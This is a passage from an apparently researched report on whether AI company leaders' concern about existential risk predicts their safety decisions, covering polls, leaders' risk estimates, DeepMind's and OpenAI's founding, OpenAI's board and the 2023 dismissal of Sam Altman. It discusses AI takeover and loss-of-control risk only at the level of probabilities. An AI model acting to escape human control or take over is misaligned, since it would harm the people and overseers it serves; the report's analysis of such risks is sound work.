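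Industry employees in the sample were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.57 for safety researchers. But the sample had fewer than twenty industry employees and about ten safety researchers, too few to say much about AI companies.

### What the public thinks

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many people first learned that AI researchers discuss the odds of human extinction. Several American polls came out in the following weeks.

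Public polls on AI risk measured different things, which are easy to confuse. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of people were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though they worried much more about people using AI to hurt each other. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll from the same week with a similar finding. It may be the same poll, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent evidence.

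A person might call either a 3% or a 40% chance a "moderate risk", so these results don't show that two-thirds of Americans expect AI to kill them. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities, the public was more optimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. The public gave a 35% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 70% for the median superforecaster.

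Support for slowing AI development is a separate measure from perceived risk. In an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64% said the pace was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but just as many said the same about protecting workers, so some people who want a slower pace may be thinking of their jobs. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

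This shift in public opinion is a confounder for a study of company leaders. A company that delayed a model in October 2026 may have done so because its leaders were worried about the risk, or because caution had become good public relations. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

### What the leaders have said

Signatures on the May 2023 statement on extinction risk distinguish companies better when leaders other than chief executives are included. Besides Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the Future of Life Institute lists three more of Anthropic's founders, two more leaders of Google DeepMind, and an OpenAI director, Adam D'Angelo. It lists no one from Meta. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called AI deception one of the "longer-term theoretical risks", and said he worried more about an untrustworthy government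 or company getting hold of very strong AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of existential risk "complete B.S." At Google, which owns DeepMind, the concern is found one level below the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said that the biggest risk could be missing out.

The Chinese companies are harder to classify. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, signed a much stronger statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

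Fewer AI company leaders have put a number on the risk than have signed statements about it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei, who in 2023 put the odds of a disaster "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. That could include a disaster from which humanity recovers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Elon Musk at 10–30%, a wider range than the 10–20% he gave in 2024, and has no figure for Altman or Hassabis. Hassabis has compared AI to nuclear energy and said in 2023 that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change.

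Such lists are only a rough guide to people's views. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts LeCun below 0.01%, whereas Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports him saying that any estimate is a wild guess. Three sources put the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%, a hundredfold range in the implied chance of survival.

Altman's tone has changed the most. In 2015 he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and early in 2023 he still spoke of "lights out for all of us". That year he asked the Senate for federal licensing of AI. By 2025 he was telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. His tone began to soften before OpenAI's safety-minded directors left, so their departure does not fully explain the change. In an interview shortly before they dismissed him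 in November 2023, Altman said that he did not expect everyone to go extinct. OpenAI continued to describe the risks in more serious terms than he did. In November 2025 the company wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic.

Musk has become more resigned to the risk than reassured about it. In 2025 he said that in the long term "AI's gonna be in charge, to be totally frank, not humans", which comes close to predicting the loss of control he used to warn about.

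By contrast, Paul Christiano, by then an OpenAI Foundation director, raised his estimate. In September he had put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three. About two months later, at a lecture in Toronto, he spoke of "maybe 20 percent" within a year, according to *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026). A week after that, he said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" in a podcast episode released on 16 November (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

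These figures are not directly comparable, although they appear to show his estimate jumping fivefold and then halving within a week. The 20% covered any disruption of normal life by AI, including collateral damage, while the 10% covered only an AI takeover. His phrase "more like 10% than 1%" also compares orders of magnitude. The midpoint between 1% and 10% on a ratio scale is about 3.2%, so his old figure of 4% was already slightly closer to 10%. He probably did become more worried, though it is hard to tell by how much. He told Patel that a hypothetical risk had turned into a severe one for the next six to twelve months, and he cited the recent mathematical results as a reason. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

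EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) adds that Christiano's three-year figure rises from 15% to about 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. If both figures described the same moment, he would have to think it at most 30% likely that the companies take no such steps, because 0.3 × 50% already accounts for the full 15%. His lower figure therefore depends partly on how cautious he expects the companies to be. This makes it hard to predict safety decisions from anyone's probability estimate. A chief executive who gives a low probability may think the technology is harmless, or may think it very dangerous but trust the company to be careful. Those beliefs would lead to different decisions, but asking about the size of the risk would not distinguish them. A better question would be how large the risk would be if companies went as fast as possible.

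### Seven directors drawn at random

Suppose a company fills a seven-person board by drawing names at random from a large pool of AI researchers, of whom a share p are concerned. The chance that nobody on the board is concerned is (1 − p)⁷. The chance of a concerned majority is the sum of the binomial probabilities for four to seven concerned directors. If "concerned" means giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, p is 38%, and the board has no concerned members 3.5% of the time and a concerned majority 25% of the time.

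Newer surveys give different answers, mainly because they define concern differently. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 61% of respondents thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was at or above the level at which they would push for action. This measure is closest to what this report means by existential-risk concern because respondents decide for themselves how much risk is too much, although a catastrophe need not be existential.

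| What counts as concern | Share of pool | No concerned director | Concerned majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% on extremely bad outcomes (Grace and colleagues) | 38% | 3.5% | 25% |
| At least 10% on extinction or disempowerment from uncontrollable AI (Grace and colleagues) | 51% | 0.7% | 52% |
| At least 10% on an AI catastrophe by 2100, if progress is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute) | 50% or more | 0.8% or less | 50% or more |
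| Risk at or above one's own threshold for action (IST) | 61% | 0.1% | 73% |
| Agrees that researchers should be concerned (Field) | 77% | under 0.01% | 95% |

Under any of the definitions of concern, a board would rarely end up with no concerned members by chance. A concerned majority could be anything from unusual to nearly certain, depending on the definition. Anyone who says that a company has "a safety-minded board" should therefore explain what directors would have to believe to count as safety-minded.

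Real boards are difficult to compare with a random one because most directors have never given a number. Christiano's three-year estimate puts at least one member of OpenAI's nonprofit board above 10%, and Amodei's range does the same for Anthropic's board. If each member had a 38% chance of being above 10%, a random board of seven would include at least one such member 96.5% of the time, so these two cases are no evidence that either company selected for concern. Six or seven such members would be evidence, because a random board would have that many only 1.4% of the time. For Meta, we can say only that its chief executive has publicly played down the risk.

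Companies also look for directors with experience in finance, law or running large organisations, not for authors of machine-learning conference papers, and these directors may never have considered the question. More importantly, companies choose their directors deliberately, unlike in the example. If boards were random, two companies with p = 38% would differ in whether they had a concerned majority about 38% of the time, purely by luck, and researchers could compare their decisions almost as in an experiment. But concerned founders may pick concerned directors, which would make that comparison unreliable.

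### Are the warnings publicity?

All of this assumes that leaders mean what they say, which many people doubt. A company that says its product could end the world also implies that the product is powerful, which may attract investors and engineers. Talk of extinction can also draw attention away from present harms and encourage rules that large companies find easier to follow than small ones. If these doubts are right, a leader's warnings would predict press releases about safety but not restraint that hurts the company's business.

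If warnings were good for business, however, more companies would probably issue them. Zuckerberg and Pichai have at least as much AI to sell as Amodei does, and they have mostly done the opposite. Musk and Altman were also calling AI a threat to humanity in 2014 and 2015, before OpenAI had a product. Many people with nothing to sell give similar estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, and more than a third of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave 10% or more.

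These replies work better against the claim that the industry invented the danger than against the claim that a particular executive is exaggerating it. Altman's record fits a cynical reading quite well. Fear of AI helped OpenAI recruit idealistic researchers when it was a small nonprofit, and he played the fear down once it threatened to bring regulation. But he may also have become less worried after watching millions of people use ChatGPT without disaster, and his public statements alone cannot show which explanation is right.

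Wilkins similarly complains that someone with Christiano's beliefs should be ripping the wires out of the walls, not sitting on OpenAI's board. But Christiano has said that he joined to reduce the risk, and someone who expects other companies to continue regardless could sincerely make that choice. His decision shows only that concern about existential risk does not by itself settle whether someone should join an AI company, leave it or fight it.

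When and where a leader gave a warning helps show whether they believed it. A warning from 2015, when most people would have found it eccentric, is better evidence of belief than one from autumn 2026, when most Americans wanted AI to slow down and, as Ortutay and Sanders note, leaders of AI companies were calling for that themselves. A company can be held liable if statements in a prospectus such as Anthropic's mislead investors, although lawyers have their own reasons to list every conceivable risk.

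## Concerned founders and the first attempts at control, 2010 to 2020

DeepMind's founders worried about AI before they had a product. Shane Legg started the company in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The following year, he told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", followed closely by an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. According to TIME, he used to raise such risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, and later led DeepMind's research on keeping powerful AI under control.

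Legg wanted to build human-level AI anyway. In the 2011 interview he said that people could hardly make such a machine safe before they understood how it would work. He also feared an arms race if companies and governments panicked about the danger. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes the founders' belief that they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Peter Thiel, their main early backer, supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million. According to *DeepMind and Google*, he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of advanced AI taking too long to arrive.

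### What Google promised DeepMind

Hassabis had told his staff that independence was the best way to keep DeepMind's technology from becoming dangerous. Then large companies began paying enormous sums for AI researchers, and he decided he had to sell. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders set two conditions. The buyer could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do whatever a human brain can. Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but would not accept the conditions. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $650 million.

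The founders may have preferred Google for other reasons too, but they apparently gave up money in exchange for a promise of oversight. The sale is therefore good evidence that their concern was sincere.

The promise had little visible effect. The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015 at the offices of SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind. The Guardian asked several times for information about the board and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis called it "an internal board". DeepMind would not say who sat on it or what they discussed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed any decisions.

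DeepMind's leaders also spent years asking Google for more independence. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that they had proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure like a nonprofit's. Google called off the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board consisting mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. The Verge Today points out that Google was covering DeepMind's large losses, which probably weakened the founders' case.

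From 2014 to 2021, the founders' concern predicted what they asked for, but they no longer owned the company and could not make Google agree. Their best chance to secure real powers for the ethics board was before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* laments that Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything the department wants. Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

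### "Someone other than Google"

A popular story traces OpenAI to Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, looked forward to a future in which digital minds compete with humans, and called Musk a "specieist" for taking the humans' side. Musk later said this was "the last straw".

The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that the plan was older. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". By 24 June, Musk had agreed to an outline in which safety was "a first-class requirement". Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. Researchers' pay would not depend on what they built.

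In November Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has a similar power over releases. Like the bylaw Altman described, it does not cover models used only inside the company.

The founders were also in a hurry. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion of funding, because $100 million would look hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day in December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his researchers large counter-offers and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

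In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led much of the research, listed what OpenAI needed in order to be "in the business of building safe AGI". It had to have the best results every year, expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, grow from 55 employees to 200 by January 2020, and gain an overwhelming advantage in hardware. The list did not include safety research, but early in 2018 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into safety because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

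By then the founders were fighting over control. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that Musk tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company. Brockman and Sutskever had already said, in August 2017, that they would not let any one person have absolute control of AGI. Musk left in February 2018, and OpenAI lost a donor who had once offered to provide whatever funding others did not. Turning him down cost OpenAI money and fits the founders' stated fear of concentrated power, but it also left them in charge.

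### The argument for building it first

Altman's first email contains an argument that AI companies have relied on ever since. Nobody can stop AI, so careful people should build it before careless people do. Whether this justifies founding another company depends on how much the company speeds everyone up. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is r₁ if the current leader gets there first and r₂ if the newcomer does, and the newcomer's chance of winning is p. Competition also adds a risk s, whoever wins, by leaving less time for safety work. The new company lowers the total risk only if

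p × (r₁ − r₂) > s.

Suppose, for illustration, that r₁ is 20%, r₂ is 10% and p is 30%. The newcomer then reduces risk by three percentage points, so founding it is a mistake if the extra competition adds more than three. Musk thought OpenAI's chances were lower than 30%. In an email quoted by Fortune, he wrote that even inside Tesla the probability of its becoming a counterweight to Google was small and "just isn't zero". If p were 5%, the benefit would fall to half a percentage point, and a little added risk from competition would cancel it.

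The difference between r₁ and r₂ is also doubtful. The rival that OpenAI's founders feared most was DeepMind, whose own founders had started it partly because they feared AI. Musk complained that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", a worry about who would hold power and only indirectly about whether the AI would be safe. People who found AI companies tend to think they are the careful ones. If each new group decides that the last one is not careful enough, people will keep founding companies for the same reason.

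The size of s is harder to estimate. OpenAI did not start the bidding for researchers, since Google had paid $44 million for Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in 2012. But the founders' pay rises and hardware plans presumably intensified the competition. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google rushed out its own chatbot, which is fairly direct evidence that one company's speed affected another's.

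Gregory argues in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that the people most worried about AI safety became the ones accelerating AI development. Their worry did not always make them cautious about their own work. AIChief's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* quotes Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser who later joined its board, pleading with Musk to find a way to slow Hassabis down. She called this the only clearly good action she could see. Musk doubted he could do it.

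Critics also have an explanation for why people who fear AI would keep building it. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that an engineer may expect everyone to die but carry on because he thinks his own work barely changes the odds and it brings him money and respect. That may describe some employees, but it fits the founders less well because they thought their own company could change the outcome.

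The belief that AGI was near is a confounder that could account for much of the link between concern and speed in these years, so the link doesn't show that fear itself made anyone build faster. In 2010 most experts thought human-level AI was so distant that Legg's forecast of a 50% chance by 2028 seemed crazy. Anyone who thought it might be near had a reason both to be afraid and to found a company. An outsider could still have used concern to predict who would start AI companies, but it would have been less useful for predicting how cautious those companies would be.

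### A board seat for $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the effective altruism movement, tried to influence OpenAI through a seat on its board. It recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Under the deal its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Effective altruists look for problems that are large, neglected and possible to fix, as *Empire of AI* (2025) explains, and many of them had concluded that AI risk was one.

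Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says that the grant was mostly meant to gain a role in OpenAI's decisions. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. It received no equity, and was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early enthusiasm for distributing AI as widely as possible, but thought that OpenAI had since moved closer to its view.

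Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, attend all-hands meetings, and argue for more alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend) and more analysis of future policy problems. A director with that much access depends less on what the chief executive chooses to tell the board. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, also advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties must have kept him well informed, but they also made it harder for him to judge staff disputes impartially.

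Karnofsky had far more information than power. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists six directors at the end of 2017 and eight at the end of 2020, so his share of the votes fell from a sixth to an eighth. The money also gave him no control over how OpenAI spent it. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that the planned expansion to 5,000 processors would cost $17–18 million over the next year, so a $10 million instalment of general support could have paid for more than half of it.

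Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, and the public evidence still doesn't settle that question. Three months after the grant, Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others published a method for training AI from human judgments, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. The method became one of the most widely used alignment techniques and helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. But the researchers were already working at the two companies, so Karnofsky's arrival is unlikely to explain their work.

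Later assessments of the grant rely on private information. In an online discussion, someone who had reviewed the 2016 correspondence and talked to Karnofsky wrote that he had pressed OpenAI's leadership to spend time on safety and governance. This person thought that OpenAI would have raised money sooner without the grant, and hoped that taking part had slowed AI progress. Another participant recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the board seat had led to good changes but that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them. Critics replied that the $30 million probably helped OpenAI move faster. Karnofsky has acknowledged that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

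### The charter, the profit cap and GPT-2

In April 2018, while Karnofsky was on its board, OpenAI published a charter in which it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also repeated its founders' argument that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocating safety would not be enough.

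The promise to stop competing is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was. The promise also applies most naturally when OpenAI is clearly behind and has the least to lose by stopping. In a close race between several companies, where the pressure to cut corners would be strongest, each could reasonably say that nobody else was about to win.

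In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control to raise the billions it expected to need for computing. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Despite these limits, employees could now share in the profits, although Altman had planned in 2015 to keep pay separate from what researchers built. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later.

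OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a model that continues a passage of text in plausible prose, was the clearest act of restraint in this period. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The company feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a version with 124 million parameters immediately, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November.

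During those nine months OpenAI and outside researchers looked for signs of harm. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Readers in a Cornell survey rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next-largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output. Misuse may have been rare because of the delay, or because the model was never very dangerous. The delay could not have lasted much longer, since two Brown University graduates had published their own copy in August, using about $50,000 of computing.

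Concern does seem to have come before the decision to withhold GPT-2. Sutskever had written in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. But GPT-2 was not a product, so OpenAI gave up little by withholding it, though researchers who thought it was a publicity stunt mocked the company. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, on its own servers and charged for access. That made misuse easier to stop, but it also brought in revenue, so an unworried company might well have done the same.

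### The people who left

Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-3. In December 2020 OpenAI announced that he was leaving, and in 2021 he and about 15 engineers and scientists started Anthropic. The company's governance came to include the trust described earlier.

Accounts differ on why Amodei and other researchers left OpenAI. Metz and colleagues, citing five people familiar with the matter, report that Amodei thought the Microsoft deal was making the company too commercial, and that he and other researchers left after failing to persuade the board to push Altman out. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that they had not left over the Microsoft deal or over selling products, and pointed out that he had helped commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to do such things and whether they could trust the leadership's motives. He thought it was unproductive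 to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own.

The two accounts could both be true if the Microsoft deal was one of several disputes that damaged trust. Amodei has an interest in playing down the commercial objection, because Anthropic has since taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. In either account, the departing researchers did not object to building powerful AI quickly. They had helped do so, and they founded another company to continue that work.

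If the report of their appeal to the board is right, the appeal was the first known attempt by safety-minded staff to use OpenAI's directors against its chief executive. It failed even though one of the directors, Karnofsky, had joined to oversee safety and was married to Amodei's sister. The public does not know how Karnofsky responded or whether the board ever voted. He resigned in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife was helping to start Anthropic.

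## OpenAI's safety-minded directors and the dismissal of Sam Altman, 2021 to 2023

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who had worked at Holden Karnofsky's grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. Karnofsky left the board that autumn. Loeber infers that he chose her to take over his seat. A reader replied that the grant had secured the seat for only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated her but not imposed her on OpenAI's board, which chose its own members.

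The board then had nine members, and most of them had given some sign of existential-risk concern.

| Director | On the board | Evidence of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive | From 2015 | Called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity in 2015; signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk |
| Greg Brockman, president | From 2017 or earlier | Wrote in 2018 that winning doesn't matter "if everyone dies" |
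| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | From 2017 or earlier | Helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI |
| Reid Hoffman, investor | March 2018 to January 2023 | Little |
| Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora | From April 2018 | Signed the 2023 statement |
| Tasha McCauley, technology entrepreneur | November 2018 to November 2023 | Advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group |
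| Shivon Zilis, adviser to Elon Musk | 2019 or 2020 to March 2023 | Urged Musk to find a way to slow DeepMind down |
| Will Hurd, former congressman | May 2021 to July 2023 | Little |
| Helen Toner | September 2021 to November 2023 | Worked on AI risk; advised the same research group as McCauley |

The table shows some evidence of concern for all six directors still on the board in the summer of 2023, including Altman. Someone who rated them by their statements and affiliations would have called the board unusually concerned, but could not have used those ratings to predict its four-to-two split over dismissing him.

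Much of the evidence about these directors comes from the lawsuit Musk brought in 2024, in which he accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves from a charity he had funded. The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. A nine-member advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The judge accepted the verdict on 18 May and dismissed his claims. She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its charitable purpose, Fortune (2026) reported. Because the case was decided on timing, the court never ruled on whether Altman had deceived his directors. The witnesses testified under oath, but about events at least two years old. Several also had money or a reputation at stake, including Zilis, who has four children with Musk.

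### Three departures and a deadlock

Hoffman stepped down in January 2023, citing possible conflicts with his investments, but he may not have gone willingly. One of Loeber's readers cites a press report that Altman forced him out, and Hoffman had recently co-founded a rival AI company, Inflection. According to texts from October 2022 quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Sutskever felt betrayed by this and Altman called it "an uncareful decision". Zilis left in March. She told a friend in texts mentioned in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* that she had to resign because of Musk's "effort", apparently his plan for a competing company. Hurd left in July to run for president, which would have been hard to do while on the board of a charity that has to stay out of election campaigns.

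As far as anyone knows, none of the three left over safety, and nobody had selected the remaining six as a group. The departures were fairly close to a natural experiment, but not a clean one, because the AI boom gave Hoffman and Musk a reason to start rival companies and also raised the stakes of everything OpenAI did.

With six directors instead of nine, the board needed four votes for a majority rather than five, and Altman's opponents had four. Loeber suggests that the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. Two would have had to stay to deprive the four of a majority, because four is a majority of seven but not of eight. However, a single extra director could have warned Altman or persuaded the others not to dismiss him.

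Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He had also been watching the board's makeup, waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures therefore helped determine the board's decision. But Sutskever wanted directors who were independent of Altman, and he did not mention their views on existential risk.

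The six could not agree on replacements. The candidates included the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, who joined three years later. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with more experience of commercial start-ups, that he stalled, and that he contributed significantly to the deadlock. Any three of the six directors could block a candidate, and each side had good reason to do so, because the next director might have given the other side a majority.

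Altman had meanwhile tried to shrink the board further. In April 2023 he emailed the directors that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because Quora's product Poe gave customers access to AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner was surprised, since the board had already discussed such conflicts and decided to object only to close involvement with companies that trained competing models, and Quora did not train such models. When she pointed this out, Brockman offered a different reason. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove someone who had begun to supervise them more actively. D'Angelo stayed on the board.

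### GPT-4, ChatGPT and the directors who weren't told

Toner thought D'Angelo had become more active after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to the board in the summer of 2022 and he saw how fast the technology was advancing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and released it in March 2023. It spent much of those seven months testing the model and training it to refuse dangerous requests. The delay looks like costly restraint, because the company needed revenue and feared its rivals, but OpenAI also needed time to turn a raw model into something people would pay for. The former directors don't seem to have claimed that the wait was their idea.

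During the wait, a test of GPT-4 also reached users in India without review by the joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft, which was supposed to review models before release. McCauley testified that Altman failed to tell the directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls this test one of the red flags that led to his dismissal. Another, according to McCauley, was Altman's assurance that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.

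OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a slightly different version, in which she first heard when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Zilis testified that the whole board voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. "The whole board" must mean the directors who did not work at OpenAI, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors too.

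The executives arguably had reason not to notify the board before launching ChatGPT. It ran on a refined version of a model that OpenAI already sold to developers, and few people there expected it to become famous. A chief executive doesn't normally ask the board's permission for a research demo. If the directors' concern really was that widespread, they had the votes to require notice before the next launch, but they do not appear to have done so.

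Commercial pressure may explain part of the hurry. Musk's lawyers wrote in a court filing that Microsoft had told Altman OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to get the next $10 billion of investment. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, apparently gave Altman a list of complaints in September 2022. She wrote that $100 million was the company's most cited goal, and that Altman thought it didn't matter how they got there.

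There is no public evidence that, in more than two years, this board delayed, restricted or halted a model. Its clearest acts concerned the board itself. The directors kept D'Angelo on the board, and he, Toner and McCauley talked Altman out of donating several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign while Altman expected Hurd to return as a director. They also discovered that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up fund, although he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. D'Angelo learned of the possible conflicts at a dinner where other investors asked him about the fund.

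Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so no clear-cut test can show that a model is safe. Directors therefore have to trust the chief executive's account of what the staff tried and worried about, rather than relying mainly on a test result.

### A memo made of screenshots

In October 2023 Toner published *Decoding Intentions*, the report on costly signals described earlier, which criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board. Removing her would presumably have taken four of the six votes, so Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have needed one more. McCauley's vote would have been enough, and she testified that Altman had falsely claimed she had said Toner should obviously go.

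Sutskever then changed sides. Fortune (2026) quotes Toner's testimony that the dismissal began when Sutskever confided his worries about Altman. After several conversations, D'Angelo or all three outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. On the first page he wrote that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs", and setting them against one another. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make" the discussions "disappear". Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss Altman.

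Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever named several people who could confirm the stories, but he had not spoken to them and knew of no other director who had. He included a claim that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was describing a conversation with another OpenAI executive. When asked why he had not checked another of Murati's claims with the person concerned, he said it had not occurred to him.

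Later testimony partly supports the most serious safety allegation in the memo. Murati had told Sutskever that Altman lied to her about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, needed to go before the safety board. In 2026 she repeated this under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had told her the legal department considered a review unnecessary, and that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether this was true. But she had sent the model for review anyway, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports. Musk's lawyer contended at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, which is hard to reconcile with her account. Sutskever did not know either way when he gave his deposition, and said he had since learned "the critical importance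 of firsthand knowledge".

As in Adams and Ferreira's model of tough boards, the outside directors had a chief executive who told them little. They relied instead on two of his subordinates, and most of the evidence came from one of them. An outside investigator could have interviewed the people named in the memo before the board voted, but that would have taken weeks, and Altman would probably have heard about it.

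### Five days in November

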